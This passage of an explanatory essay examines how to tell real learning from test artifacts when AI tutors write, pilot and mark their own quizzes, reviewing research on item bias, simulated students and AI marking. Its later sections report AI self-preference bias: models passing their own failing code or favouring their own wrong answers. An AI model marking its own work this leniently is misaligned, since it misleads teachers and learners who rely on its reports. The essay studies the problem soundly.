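Now suppose the tutor's pupils have got used to its quizzes. They know how it phrases a question and how it wants a fraction typed, and this familiarity raises their scores by 0.5 SD on every item. The true impact is still 0.2. δ is therefore 0.7 for all ten items, the plain mean and the robust estimate are both 0.7, and Δ is 0.

This is a limit on what the data contain, so a better formula would not help. The effect on each item is a sum:

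δi = impact + artifact on item i

As with the single pizza item, the whole quiz can't separate impact from artifact if the artifact is the same on every item. An impact of 0.2 with an artifact of 0.5 produces exactly the same pattern of answers as an impact of 0.7 with no artifact, or no impact with an artifact of 0.7. Testing a million more children would measure the 0.7 more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it is impact. Adding more items with the same artifact wouldn't help either.

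Any method for separating impact from DIF must rely on an assumption. Using anchor items assumes that the anchors are free of DIF. The robust estimate needs no anchors, which *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2025) describes as its main virtue, but it assumes that the most common effect is the true one. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) sets out a similar condition for experiments on traits that researchers can measure only indirectly, such as authoritarianism. An experiment identifies the effect on the trait only if the treatment does not change the measurement errors. The paper recommends diversifying the measures, which in the school's case would mean adding some that do not share the tutor's wording and format.

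The Delta test can miss an artifact even if its size varies across items. The robust estimate follows the most common item effect and the plain mean follows the average, so the two differ only when the effects are lopsided. If familiarity added between 0.3 and 0.7 SD, spread evenly across the items, the effects would range from 0.5 to 0.9 and both estimates would still be about 0.7. Halpin gives a more contrived example with three items whose effects are 1, 4 and 10. The plain mean is 5, and so is the weighted mean with weights of 0, 5/6 and 1/6, although no item has an effect of 5 and at least one item is supposed to be free of DIF.

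On the other hand, "the same on every item" has to mean the same in units of ability. If familiarity with the format instead added 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer on every item, δ would rise by 1.0 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 but by only 0.25 on an item with a discrimination of 2. An analyst might notice that δ had risen most on the least discriminating items.

A significant Delta test is good evidence that something other than a general gain in ability is affecting the scores. A result near zero is much weaker evidence that the gain is real, particularly when one model wrote both the lessons and all the items. A language model that gives every question the style of its lessons probably affects the scores more evenly, and so is harder to detect, than a human author who borrows three questions from the worksheets.

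### How much of the gap do uneven items explain?

Halpin and Gilbert applied their method to 34 datasets from 22 randomised trials of educational programmes in 13 countries. Δ was significantly different from zero in eight of the datasets. Chance alone would produce one or two such results, though three of the eight came from the same study. The robust method gave no weight to at least a tenth of the items in 13 datasets and kept every item in 11. Estimates from the small trials and short tests had wide margins of error, so some of the non-significant results may only reflect a lack of data.

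The effects in this collection were 0.30 SD larger on researcher-made tests than on independent ones, in line with older meta-analyses. Once Halpin and Gilbert adjusted for the size of Δ in each dataset, the gap fell to about 0.15 SD and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that DIF largely explained the gap, but cautioned that this was tentative because only 11 of the 34 outcomes were independent measures and several of those came from one study.

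Another reason for caution is that the regression kept the plain means and added the absolute size of Δ as a predictor, rather than replacing each plain mean with its robust counterpart and measuring the gap again. Since Δ is the plain mean minus the robust estimate, a large plain mean will often come with a large Δ, and the predictor partly contains what it is supposed to explain. Using the absolute size also treats a dataset in which DIF made the effect look too small the same as one in which DIF inflated it.

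By contrast, allowing for variation between items in Gilbert and Soland's 2026 analysis reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, although many of the datasets were the same. Halpin's 2026 poster, *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, attributes 68% of the gap between effects on researcher-made tests (0.30 SD) and independent ones (0.05 SD) to "item-level bias". The poster does not give the calculation, but it reports one case in which an overall effect of 0.157 SD dropped to 0.055 SD when the influence of outlying items was removed.

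Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gilbert and Soland used the standard deviation of the item effects, which shows how uneven they are but not whether the unevenness inflates the average. In the ten-item quiz, the standard deviation is 0.32 whether the tutor has rehearsed three items or seven, but the plain mean is 0.41 with three and 0.69 with seven. Halpin's Δ estimates the inflation itself, as long as most of the items are clean.

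The starting gaps also differ by a factor of two, and the two papers made some different choices in arriving at them. Halpin and Gilbert left out trials with 500 people or fewer, while Gilbert and Soland included some with under 250 and adjusted every effect for scores before the teaching. An earlier draft of the second paper shows how sensitive the answer is to such choices. Gilbert and Soland's *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences* (2024) analysed 45 effects from 30 studies and reported that the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.15 SD, or by more than a third. It attributed the fall to how much the effects varied between items and how closely they tracked the items' easiness. After Gilbert and Soland added nine effects and revised the analysis, easiness no longer helped to explain the gap.

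The 2026 analysis has the largest sample but only a rough measure of the problem. Halpin's measure is closer to the question, but the 68% figure is hard to check. Uneven items probably explain some of the gap, perhaps anywhere from a seventh to two thirds of it. The remainder can't be assumed to be genuine learning, because a researcher-made test whose items all favoured the programme equally would widen the gap without adding to either measure of unevenness.

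### Uneven gains can also be real

Many treatments work on some parts of a construct and not others. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, analysed 24 trials of a common type of antidepressant, which scored patients on a 17-item scale covering symptoms from low mood to weight loss. The drugs helped on average, but the effects varied so much between items that their standard deviation was nearly as large as the average effect. Most of the benefit was on six items, including depressed mood, guilt and anxiety. It would be odd to call this variation an artifact, because the drugs relieved some symptoms more than others.

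Lessons can be selective in the same way. Suppose three of the ten quiz items are about adding fractions and seven are about comparing or multiplying them, and the tutor has taught only adding, but taught it well. The effects are 0.7 on the three adding items and 0 on the rest, so the plain mean is 0.21 and the robust estimate is 0. Zero is a fair answer to whether the children became better at fractions in general, but a parent would be wrong to take it to mean that they had learned nothing. If the ten items represent the subject in the right proportions, 0.21 is a good summary of the average improvement.

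A revised version of Halpin and Gilbert's paper, *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects Are Unduly Influenced by Item-Level Heterogeneity*, separates three quantities a researcher might want: the impact on the construct, the average effect on the test items, and the effect on each item. It still reports that the average effect on the items often overstated the impact on the construct, more so on researcher-made tests.

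Uneven effects, whether from learning or rehearsal, also make the average less certain, because another author might have chosen ten different items. If the item effects have a standard deviation of 0.32, choosing ten items at random adds a standard error of 0.32/√10, or about 0.1 SD, to the average. Only adding items can reduce this error, however many children take the quiz. In the simulations by Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, standard errors were up to 50% too small when the analysis ignored this variation. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) considered treatments that helped on some items, did harm on others and had no effect on average. An analysis that allowed for the variation wrongly found an effect in 4.1% to 6.1% of cases, close to the intended 5%. The paper concludes that analysts who want to generalise beyond the items on the test must allow for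 this variation, even when the test is highly informative.

Uneven effects across items are common enough to matter. Halpin and Gilbert cite an analysis of 46 trials in education, economics and health, in which effects varied significantly between items on 46 of the 73 outcome measures. Gilbert and Soland mention a trial whose estimated effect shrank by 40% when the analysts left out a single item.

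A tutor that rehearses mainly easy items can give the false impression that it is especially good at helping weaker children. The strongest children would have got those items right anyway, so the extra marks go to the weaker ones. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, found a case of this kind in a trial of a second-grade reading programme. The size of the programme's effect on an item was correlated with how easy the item was, which made the effect seem to depend on how well the children read beforehand.

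To tell partial learning from rehearsal, an analyst needs to know what is in the items as well as how children answered them. If the taught children are 0.7 SD ahead on addition items with new numbers, new settings and none of the tutor's phrases, they have probably learned to add fractions, but they probably haven't if the lead appears only on items that repeat the pizza problem. Halpin and Gilbert suggest that researchers register in advance which items they expect the teaching to affect. Gilbert and Soland advise writing items that cover the whole construct and then checking whether the result depends on only a few of them.

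Explanations that come after the results are less reliable. In one American trial in Gilbert and Soland's collection, a first-grade reading programme had an average effect of about 0.5 SD on a vocabulary test, but an effect of more than 3 SD on one word, "settle". The programme reportedly had not taught that word directly, although anyone looking at the data would guess that the lessons had drilled it.

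## How good are test questions written by AI?

Comparing taught and untaught children item by item can expose a bad quiz, but only after the children have taken it. Test developers try to find bad items earlier. For important exams, experts write and review the items, then hundreds or thousands of people try them out, which is slow and expensive. An AI tutor that writes a new quiz for one child has to skip most of this work or give it to another model.

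### From blueprint to calibrated item

An item usually goes through six steps:

- Blueprint. The developer decides which claims the score should support and which tasks would justify them. Peh and colleagues describe a formal version, evidence-centred design, which also sets out how to score what people do. A blueprint can reveal that a test leaves out part of the subject, but not whether any particular question works.
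- Generation. Older programs filled templates such as a + b = ? with new numbers. Developers distinguished radicals, the features that change an item's difficulty, from incidentals, which should not. In adding fractions, different denominators are a radical and pizza is an incidental, except for a child whose lessons were all about pizza. A language model needs no template and can cover far more subjects, but then nobody has specified which features ought to matter.
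- Filtering. Software or a second model throws out questions that are off-topic, repetitive or missing an answer. If both models have the same blind spots, the second will miss what the first missed.
- Expert review. A teacher can spot an ambiguous question, a stray clue or a wrong option that no child would believe. But the teacher can only estimate how many children will get the item right, and may not know what the tutor covered in its lessons.
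- Trial, or pilot. Real learners answer the items. This exposes questions that almost everyone gets right or wrong, and those that strong students miss as often as weak ones. The answers alone don't explain what is wrong with a question.
- Calibration. An IRT model turns the answers into estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination. The common models assume that all the items measure a single ability, but they can't identify which ability it is.

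### A field study in 91 college classes

Most research on AI-written test questions has relied on expert opinion. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) tested them on real students. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote questions for each of 71 American college classes, using the syllabus, the course description and past homework or exams. Its prompt also included five examples of good questions, taken from a 2012 practice exam in Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a college-level course for high-school students.

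The model wrote one multiple-choice question at a time and then, in a separate step, judged it good or bad. One rejected question, for a biochemistry laboratory class, asked which mistake would get a student's report returned ungraded, which tests knowledge of the course rules rather than biochemistry. Once it had 20 good questions, the model judged them again and removed any that were unsuitable or whose answer it disputed. The ten it rated hardest became the exam. The procedure included no expert review or pilot.

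At the end of term, 1,208 students took these exams. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, answered ten questions that o3-mini had picked from the AP practice exam for their course. All the students had taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of term, and its items served as anchors.

| | AI-written questions | AP Statistics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | −0.45 | 0.35 |
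| Average discrimination | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Correct answers | about 60% | 39% |
| Reliability of a ten-item exam | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Reliability here means the share of the variation in estimated ability that comes from real differences in ability rather than measurement error, calculated at the ability level where the exam is most precise.

The AI-written questions were clearly easier, even though the judge had kept the hardest. Both kinds of question separated stronger from weaker students about equally well, with a difference in discrimination of only 0.09 (plausible range −0.09 to 0.25). Smaller studies found similar results. Isley and colleagues cite one with 36 participants, in which ChatGPT's questions discriminated slightly less well than human-written ones, and one with 207, in which they discriminated slightly better. *From Model to Classroom* (2025), which compared multiple-choice questions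 in Portuguese, found the human-written ones slightly harder and more discriminating, but neither difference was significant. Students picked the human-written wrong options more often, which suggests that people were better at inventing plausible mistakes.

This is fairly good evidence that AI can write competent exam questions, and o3-mini is well behind current models. But the comparison with the AP questions is weaker than it looks in the table, because Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random. Only statistics classes got the AP questions, and only classes in other subjects got the AI-written ones. The analysis also assumes that each student's ability stays the same all term. If students who took the AI-written exams learned more during the term than the statistics students did, the AI-written questions would look easier than they really were. This assumption also means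 the method can't measure learning, though Isley and colleagues did not use it for that.

### Two AI versions of one questionnaire

Questions can discriminate well and still measure something other than what was intended, or two things at once. Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, looked for this problem using the Body Awareness Questionnaire, which asks people to rate 18 statements about noticing changes in their bodies. ChatGPT produced two new versions, one by rewording each original statement and the other from only a brief description of what to measure. The researchers randomly assigned 178 people to one of the three versions.

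The original, the close rewording and the loosely prompted version did not differ significantly in reliability. But a factor analysis, which estimates how many separate traits underlie a set of answers, found one trait in the original and the close rewording, and two in the loosely prompted version. The close rewording had a different problem. It changed how the statements ranked by difficulty, which here means how strongly a person must have the trait to agree. The second statement was the fifth easiest to agree with in the original and the hardest in the close rewording.

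This evidence is weak. With only 56 to 65 people per version, the order would shift somewhat by chance. The number of traits also depended on small margins. The second factor fell just short of the cut-off in the original (2.18 against 2.25) and just passed it in the loosely prompted version (2.20 against 2.15). A further check by Angelelli and colleagues found that one dominant trait adequately described all three versions. Still, a tutor that makes its second quiz by rewording the first can't assume that the questions will keep their difficulty, and the quiz could have a good reliability figure even if they had changed.

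### What do AI reviewers miss?

A company could use a model instead of a teacher to review the questions. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, Kim, Khalil and Shin had a human expert and four OpenAI models follow the same instructions to rate 18 questions that AI had written for seventh- and eighth-graders. On several criteria, the expert gave about 11% of the questions the lowest of three ratings. The models almost never gave that rating, and one of them gave the answer options of all 18 questions the same rating.

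The expert objected to needless jargon, one-sided treatment of ideas that vary between cultures, and questions whose answers appeared word for word in the passage. Jargon is a textbook case of irrelevant difficulty, and answers that students can copy from the passage are a textbook case of irrelevant easiness. But Kim and colleagues had only one expert, who may have been unusually strict.

Geisler and Kortemeyer (2026), in *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work*, had far more items. A chatbot at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, wrote 543 physics problems on request for 34 students who were revising for an exam. Kortemeyer, who had taught introductory physics for over two decades, rated all of them, and three inexpensive OpenAI models did the same. The measure of agreement was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed flaws and false alarms. These are the results of the best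 model on each criterion:

| Criterion | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's own answer is correct | 0.83 |
| The problem is solvable | 0.61 |
| Exactly one option is correct | 0.57 |
| Each wrong option reflects a different misconception | 0.38 |
| Level of difficulty | 0.23 |

The models were good at checking the physics and poor at judging how students would respond to a problem. Stronger models would probably find more outright errors. It is less clear whether they would predict misconceptions or difficulty better, since those depend on the learners.

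### Simulated test-takers

Human review is possible when a product has a fixed set of questions, and Duolingo, the language-learning company, combines it with AI generation. When every learner gets a unique test, developers can't try the questions on other learners first. In one public set of American medical licensing questions, more than 300 students answered each item. To get as many answers per item for one child's new 20-item quiz, developers would need more than 6,000 answers from other children.

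A simulated pilot would take much less time than a real one. The developer tells a language model to answer as a struggling fourth-grader, then as an average one and so on, and fits an IRT model to the answers as if they came from children. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *Take Out Your Calculators*. They simulated classes of up to 300 students on 631 multiple-choice mathematics items from NAEP, the American national assessment. The share of simulated students who got an item right correlated with the real share at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. When the researchers instead asked models directly what percentage of students would succeed, the correlations were close to zero.

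Those figures average the three models that had done best on the same items, so they probably make the simulations look somewhat better than they are. The simulations were also much worse at predicting which wrong answers students choose. The most common wrong answer among simulated students matched the most common one among real students on only about 31% to 47% of items, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

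Other tests have been less encouraging. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 249 mathematics and 240 reading items from NAEP. They placed the models on the same ability scale as real students, so that a perfect imitation of the average student would be at the 50th percentile. Some of the results were:

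| Model and test | Percentile with no role | Percentile as an "average student" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-70B, grade 4 mathematics | 99.6 | 97.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, grade 4 mathematics | 89.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, grade 8 mathematics | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B, grade 12 reading | 83.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade 4 reading | 98.2 | 5.2 |

The same instruction barely affected one model but lowered another's reading performance from excellent to very weak. No combination of model and prompt worked across all the grades and both subjects. Models trained for teaching did no better than general ones. Even a model that scores at the 50th percentile may miss different questions from the ones children miss.

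Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) examined this last problem in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* They compared the probability that each of 18 models gave to each answer option with the share of people who chose it, using questions on reading, American history and economics. The researchers adjusted the models' confidence to fit the human data as closely as possible, so the results show the models at their best. On the most favourable set, reading questions for learners of English, the correlation between the models' confidence and how easy people found the questions was between 0.32 and 0.56. On some fourth-grade history questions it was negative, meaning that models tended to be more confident on questions that children found harder. For most sets of questions, no model predicted people's answers significantly better than a simple rule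 that treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. The researchers advise against using models in this way to pilot educational tests.

### Why a strong model makes a poor weak student

Training is part of the reason. Ekaterina Kochmar, a co-author of the NAEP comparison of 11 models, told Sparks (2025, *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students*) that language models are strongly primed to answer correctly. It is hard to make them answer wrongly, and harder to make them follow a particular pattern of errors. A child who believes that 1/8 is larger than 1/6 will get similar questions wrong but may do well on everything else. A model playing that child might instead make a few random mistakes.

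Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to answer as weak students, and accuracy typically moved by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o normally got 95.2% of a set of medical licensing questions right, and 96.0% when answering as a weak student. Many questions that people find hard are easy for models. Of the hardest third of the medical questions, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models.

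If nearly every simulated student gets nearly every item right, the differences in difficulty almost vanish. In the Rasch model, an IRT model in which all items discriminate equally, an item's difficulty is approximately

b ≈ ln((1 − p)/p)

where p is the share of people who answer correctly. Suppose half of all real children get one fractions item right and 80% get another. The difficulties are 0 and −1.39. Now suppose that 97% of simulated children get the first item right and 98% the second. The estimates become −3.48 and −3.89, so the gap shrinks from 1.39 to about 0.42. With 200 simulated children, that gap reflects six wrong answers on one item and four on the other, which could easily be chance. A developer would probably treat the items as equally hard. If the first quiz then has 20 items like the harder one and the second has 20 like the easier one, an average child will go from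 10 right answers to 16 without learning anything.

One response is to simulate students with weaker models. Acquaye and colleagues got their best results from Google's Gemma models, which were worse at the mathematics than several others. Llama-3.3-70B could solve 92% of the items but simulated students relatively poorly. But Säuberli and colleagues tested models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that the small ones were no more human-like. Li and colleagues found that averaging a model's difficulty ratings across several student roles raised GPT-5's average correlation with real difficulty from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute the improvement to cancelling out noise, not to successful imitation.

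A model can also judge difficulty without playing a student. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six models which of two medical exam questions real candidates would find harder, then combined thousands of these comparisons into a ranking. The best model got about 64% of the pairs right. After other signals were added, such as the models' confidence in their own answers, the predicted order correlated with the real one at 0.45 for one exam and 0.49 for another. Claude Opus 5, a much more capable Anthropic model, achieved almost the same correlations by simply rating each question.

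The subject being tested probably explains some of the difference from Acquaye's results. In Li's study, the models' ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.41 on average for mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, but at only 0.13 for medical questions. Xiong and colleagues point out that medical exam writers deliberately remove padding, misleading details and verbal clues, which leaves few surface signs of difficulty. Fractions may therefore be one of the better topics for simulation. Still, simulated difficulty seems good enough for sorting draft questions before a pilot or supplementing a small number of real answers, but not for certifying that two short quizzes are equally hard.

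### What good item statistics leave open

Suppose the tutor's company pilots its items properly, on several hundred of its own pupils. One item repeats a problem from the lessons. Among untaught children, it has a discrimination of 1.2 and a difficulty of 0.5. The lessons have raised the pupils' ability by 0.2 SD, and having rehearsed the problem gives them a further advantage of 0.7 SD on this item. If the company calibrates the item on its pupils alone, with their average ability set to 0, the discrimination is still 1.2 but the difficulty is −0.4. Both figures are acceptable and close to the averages for the AI-written questions in the field study. The company can't detect the effect of rehearsal from them, because every pupil in the pilot had rehearsed the problem.

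Overlap with the lessons can even improve a question's statistics. Attentive pupils probably learn more about fractions and also remember more of the tutor's phrases, so a question that mentions "trading slices" will separate strong pupils from weak ones very well. If half the quiz consists of such questions, the total score will also measure memory of the lessons, and each of these questions will appear to discriminate well partly because it agrees with the others.

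The field study can't rule this out for its own questions. o3-mini was instructed not to base questions explicitly on the course materials, but those materials included past homework and exams, and Isley and colleagues suggest that this may be why the questions were fairly easy. Everyone who answered them had taken the course. Overlap with the materials is acceptable in a final exam, which is meant to show how well students know the course, but it would be a flaw in a trial that compared those students with others who had never seen the materials. Some users of the physics chatbot complained that its problems were always the same type with new numbers, which shows how close the overlap could get.

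Simulated learners could hide the problem further. If the model that taught "trading slices" also simulates the untaught child, it may infer what the phrase means and answer correctly, which would make the question look fair.

Good item statistics still matter, because very easy items leave little room for scores to rise, and items that don't separate stronger students from weaker ones add mostly noise. But to find out whether the items are fair to children the tutor hasn't taught, the company has to try them on children who are good at fractions and have never used the tutor.

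## What changes when the AI also marks the answers?

Suppose the tutor's company has tried its fractions questions on children who never used the tutor, and the questions are fair. The scores can still be misleading if the marking is wrong. There is little risk of this when the answer is 5/8, which any program can check against a key. The risk is greater when the tutor asks a child to explain why 1/8 is smaller than 1/6, because a person or a model has to judge the explanation.

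The usual way to check the AI's marking is to compare it with teachers' marks on a few hundred answers from real children. But a tutor that writes new questions for every child has no such answers in advance, so its developers may use simulated children again. If one model writes the questions, answers them as weak and strong children, and marks the answers, the validation loop is closed. The system seems to work when the weak children get low marks and the strong ones get high marks, but this check would miss a mistake that runs through all three steps.

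Such loops can produce high scores. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that generated school test questions and had an automated evaluator accept or reject them. Improvements to the generator raised the acceptance rate to 97.8%. But independent judges agreed only weakly with the evaluator about which questions to accept, and the paper reports no student answers to the questions.

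### Does the marking recover the intended level?

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, proposed a way to check part of the loop. Generative-evaluative agreement is the degree to which a model's marks recover the skill level that its instructions told it to imitate:

average mark for answers written at level x ≈ x

Both x and the marks run from 0 to 1. If the instructions ask for a child with a skill of 0.3 at comparing fractions, the marks for that child's answers should average about 0.3. Lee and colleagues measured how well the marks matched the intended levels using the correlation between the two and the bias, which is the average mark minus the average intended level. Both measures are necessary because a marker that added 0.1 to every mark could still have a perfect correlation. Lee and colleagues suggest that a correlation above 0.7 is good enough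 for detailed reports on a student, and one above 0.4 for simply choosing between harder and easier work.

They tested the idea on an assessment of Python programming. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, received 150 invented student profiles, each listing levels for 24 skills. It wrote each student's code for six assignments, with deliberate errors and omissions. It then marked the code in a separate request, using a detailed marking scheme. The assignments covered 23 of the 24 skills and produced 7,788 pairs of intended and marked levels.

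The correlation between the AI's marks and the intended levels was 0.698, so the marks accounted for about half of the variation in those levels. On average, they were 0.059 too high. On an eight-level scale from "Not Demonstrated" to "Mastered", the marks matched the intended level exactly 34.8% of the time and came within one level 64.4% of the time. The correlation rose to 0.92 for whole assignments, because averaging about nine skills cancels some of the errors. The profiles also ranged from absolute beginners to advanced programmers, which made them easier to rank than the members of an ordinary class.

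Agreement varied greatly between skills:

| Skill | Correlation | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a value before storing it | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Raising an exception (signalling an error) | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| Defining a class | 0.62 | +0.06 |
| Defining a subclass | 0.47 | +0.25 |
| Defining an abstract class | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| Replacing an inherited method | 0.06 | +0.19 |
| Using one call for different kinds of object | −0.03 | −0.07 |

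The skills at the top are visible in the code's syntax, so a marker can look for a particular line. Those at the bottom involve decisions about how to design a program. It is hard to write code that shows half of such a skill, or to judge how much of it a piece of code shows. For another design skill, the marks were almost identical whatever the intended level. In fractions, finding a common denominator is visible in a child's working, but understanding why it is necessary may be more like a design skill.

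Simulated students with essentially none of a skill scored an average of about 0.20 for it. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of simulating weak students, whose code tended to include fragments of the skills they were supposed to lack. In their system, such inflated scores would send some weak students to the harder assignments. If real learners' scores were inflated in the same way, a student who went from 0 to 0.9 would appear to go from 0.2 to about 0.9, and the marking would hide some of the learning.

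The experiment can't show whether the model wrote code that was too good or marked it too generously. Lee and colleagues say the overall bias confirms the direction predicted by self-preference, a language model's tendency to rate its own or similar output more highly than it deserves. But a fair marker would have produced the same bias if the code was better than the instructions asked for. They acknowledge that separating the two explanations would require people to mark the code, or to write code at known skill levels. No human learner took part, so the figures measure how well the model agrees with itself, not how accurately it marks students' work. The figures also depend heavily on which model is used. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, simulated absolute beginners averaged 44.8 marks out of 100 instead of 19.8, and 88% of all simulated students finished in the top group instead of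 24%.

### Can the writer and the marker share a misconception?

Lee and colleagues argue that their check is not a closed loop, because the intended level is an external reference. They say it can miss a bias only if the writing and the marking share "the exact same misconception". They consider this unlikely, since the two tasks use different prompts and so take different paths through the model. In their limitations section, they are more cautious and accept that errors in the two tasks could cancel out.

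Suppose a model is told to answer as a child at level 0.3 but writes answers that deserve 0.5, and a harsh marker gives them 0.3. The mark matches the intended level exactly, but the same marker will also give 0.3 to a real child whose work deserves 0.5. The intended level is only a number in a prompt and hasn't been checked against what real children can do.

The same misconception about fractions could also affect both the model's answers and its marking. If the model treats the phrase "trading slices" as a sign of understanding, it may put the phrase into its strong students' answers and then reward it when marking. Agreement would be high, although a child could have memorised the phrase.

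Experiments on other tasks suggest that models often miss their own mistakes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write programs and judge whether each program would pass a series of tests, then ran the programs to check the verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failing code 1.78 times as often as failing code from unrelated models, and for GPT-5 the ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so even a large ratio involves fairly few errors. A strong model's failures may also be hard for any judge to spot, though Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained after they controlled for difficulty. Four of the 12 models showed no clear preference for their own code.

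Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of models' preference for their own answers is justified, because strong models often give the better answer. But Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own solution 86% of the time when it solved a mathematics problem wrongly and another model solved it correctly. Reasoning for longer before judging reduced this tendency.

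None of these models was deliberately imitating a weak student, so the results don't show how often generative-evaluative agreement would be misleading, but they do make it hard to treat writing and marking as independent. Lee and colleagues' main remedy is to use a detailed marking scheme for both tasks. This should raise agreement, but anything the scheme omits will be missing from both the writing and the marking. They also recommend marking with another company's model and running a pilot with 10 to 20 real students, which is the only one of these remedies that would introduce mistakes no model invented.

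### Could children earn marks by sounding like the tutor?

Familiarity may explain some self-preference. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, meaning text that a model can predict more easily. After two weeks of lessons, children may write more like their tutor. An answer that echoes the tutor, such as "I traded the quarter for two eighths so the slices match", might then get a better mark than "you have to cut them the same size first", even if both children understand equally well. As with the pizza problem, the extra marks would count as an effect of the lessons in a randomised trial.

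There is good evidence that wording can influence a model's judgement. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) similarly found that models tended to rate their own feedback to students higher than human experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave lower marks to essays with informal or non-native phrasing, but gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers regardless of wording.

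Any effect on the marks of a child who has picked up the tutor's phrases is inferred from these results. A model wrote each favoured résumé in full, whereas a child might borrow only a phrase or two. Style may also have little effect on the mark when the marking scheme requires one specific step. Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly simply by writing each explanation twice, once in the tutor's phrases and once in plain words with the same mathematics, and having both the tutor and teachers mark the two versions.

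Marking with a different model might not solve the problem. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for AI-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, a child who sounds like one company's tutor could also get extra marks from another company's model. Pombal and colleagues did find that models preferred their own work, but in a different task. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced that preference but did not eliminate it.

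### How closely do AI marks match human marks?

Agreement between AI and human markers ranges from none to about as much as between two people. At ETS, Casabianca and colleagues had GPT-4 score essays from three of the company's tests. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. GPT-4's agreement with human raters was 0.76 for the GRE, a graduate admission test, 0.67 for Praxis, a test for future teachers, and 0.55 for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. ETS's older marking software did better on all three, with 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60.

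On 123 TOEFL essays that two people had each rated, GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly with the second rater's (0.79) than the two people's scores did with each other (0.70). Casabianca and colleagues warn that even strong agreement doesn't show that a model's reasons are appropriate.

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable result, in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*. They had five models mark 67 psychology essays at an Italian university, and every model's agreement with the human marks was close to what chance would produce (kappa near zero). However, the human marks were bunched together, averaging 26.3 out of 30 with a standard deviation of 2.2, which makes their order hard for any marker to reproduce. Two teachers had marked the essays, but the researchers could not check how well the teachers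 agreed because there was no record of who marked which essay.

Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, were more positive. Three models marked 141 literature reviews by graduate students, using a ten-point scale for each of nine criteria. Each model came within one point of its closest human marker 59% to 88% of the time. But most scores were near the average, so a marker that was fairly poor at telling strong reviews from weak ones would often come that close. The human markers and the models each agreed more within their own group than with the other group.

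Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters disagreed on most of the criteria for economics answers, and the paper points out that a model that marked more accurately than they did would agree with them less. Low agreement is harder to defend this way in mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared marks from models and experts on real students' solutions. In the cases it examined closely, the models were too generous when the reasoning looked plausible or the final answer was right. In two of those cases, the model identified the student's main error and still gave too many marks. A child who has learned only the outline of a method could therefore score too highly.

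### Can marking be consistent but wrong?

A marker is consistent if it gives the same answer the same mark every time. Its marks are valid if they reflect what the learner knows. A tutor that always gives full marks for "trading slices" is consistent, even if learners can give that answer without understanding it.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models mark 996 short science answers three times each. The reliability of the averaged marks was between 0.977 and 0.992, but their correlation with official labels of "correct" or "incorrect" was only 0.56 to 0.63. The correlation is low partly because a label with two values can't closely track marks spread over a range. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the best model would give the correct one a higher mark about 91% of the time. Reliability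 measures only how consistent the marks are, so it doesn't show how often the model fails to do this.

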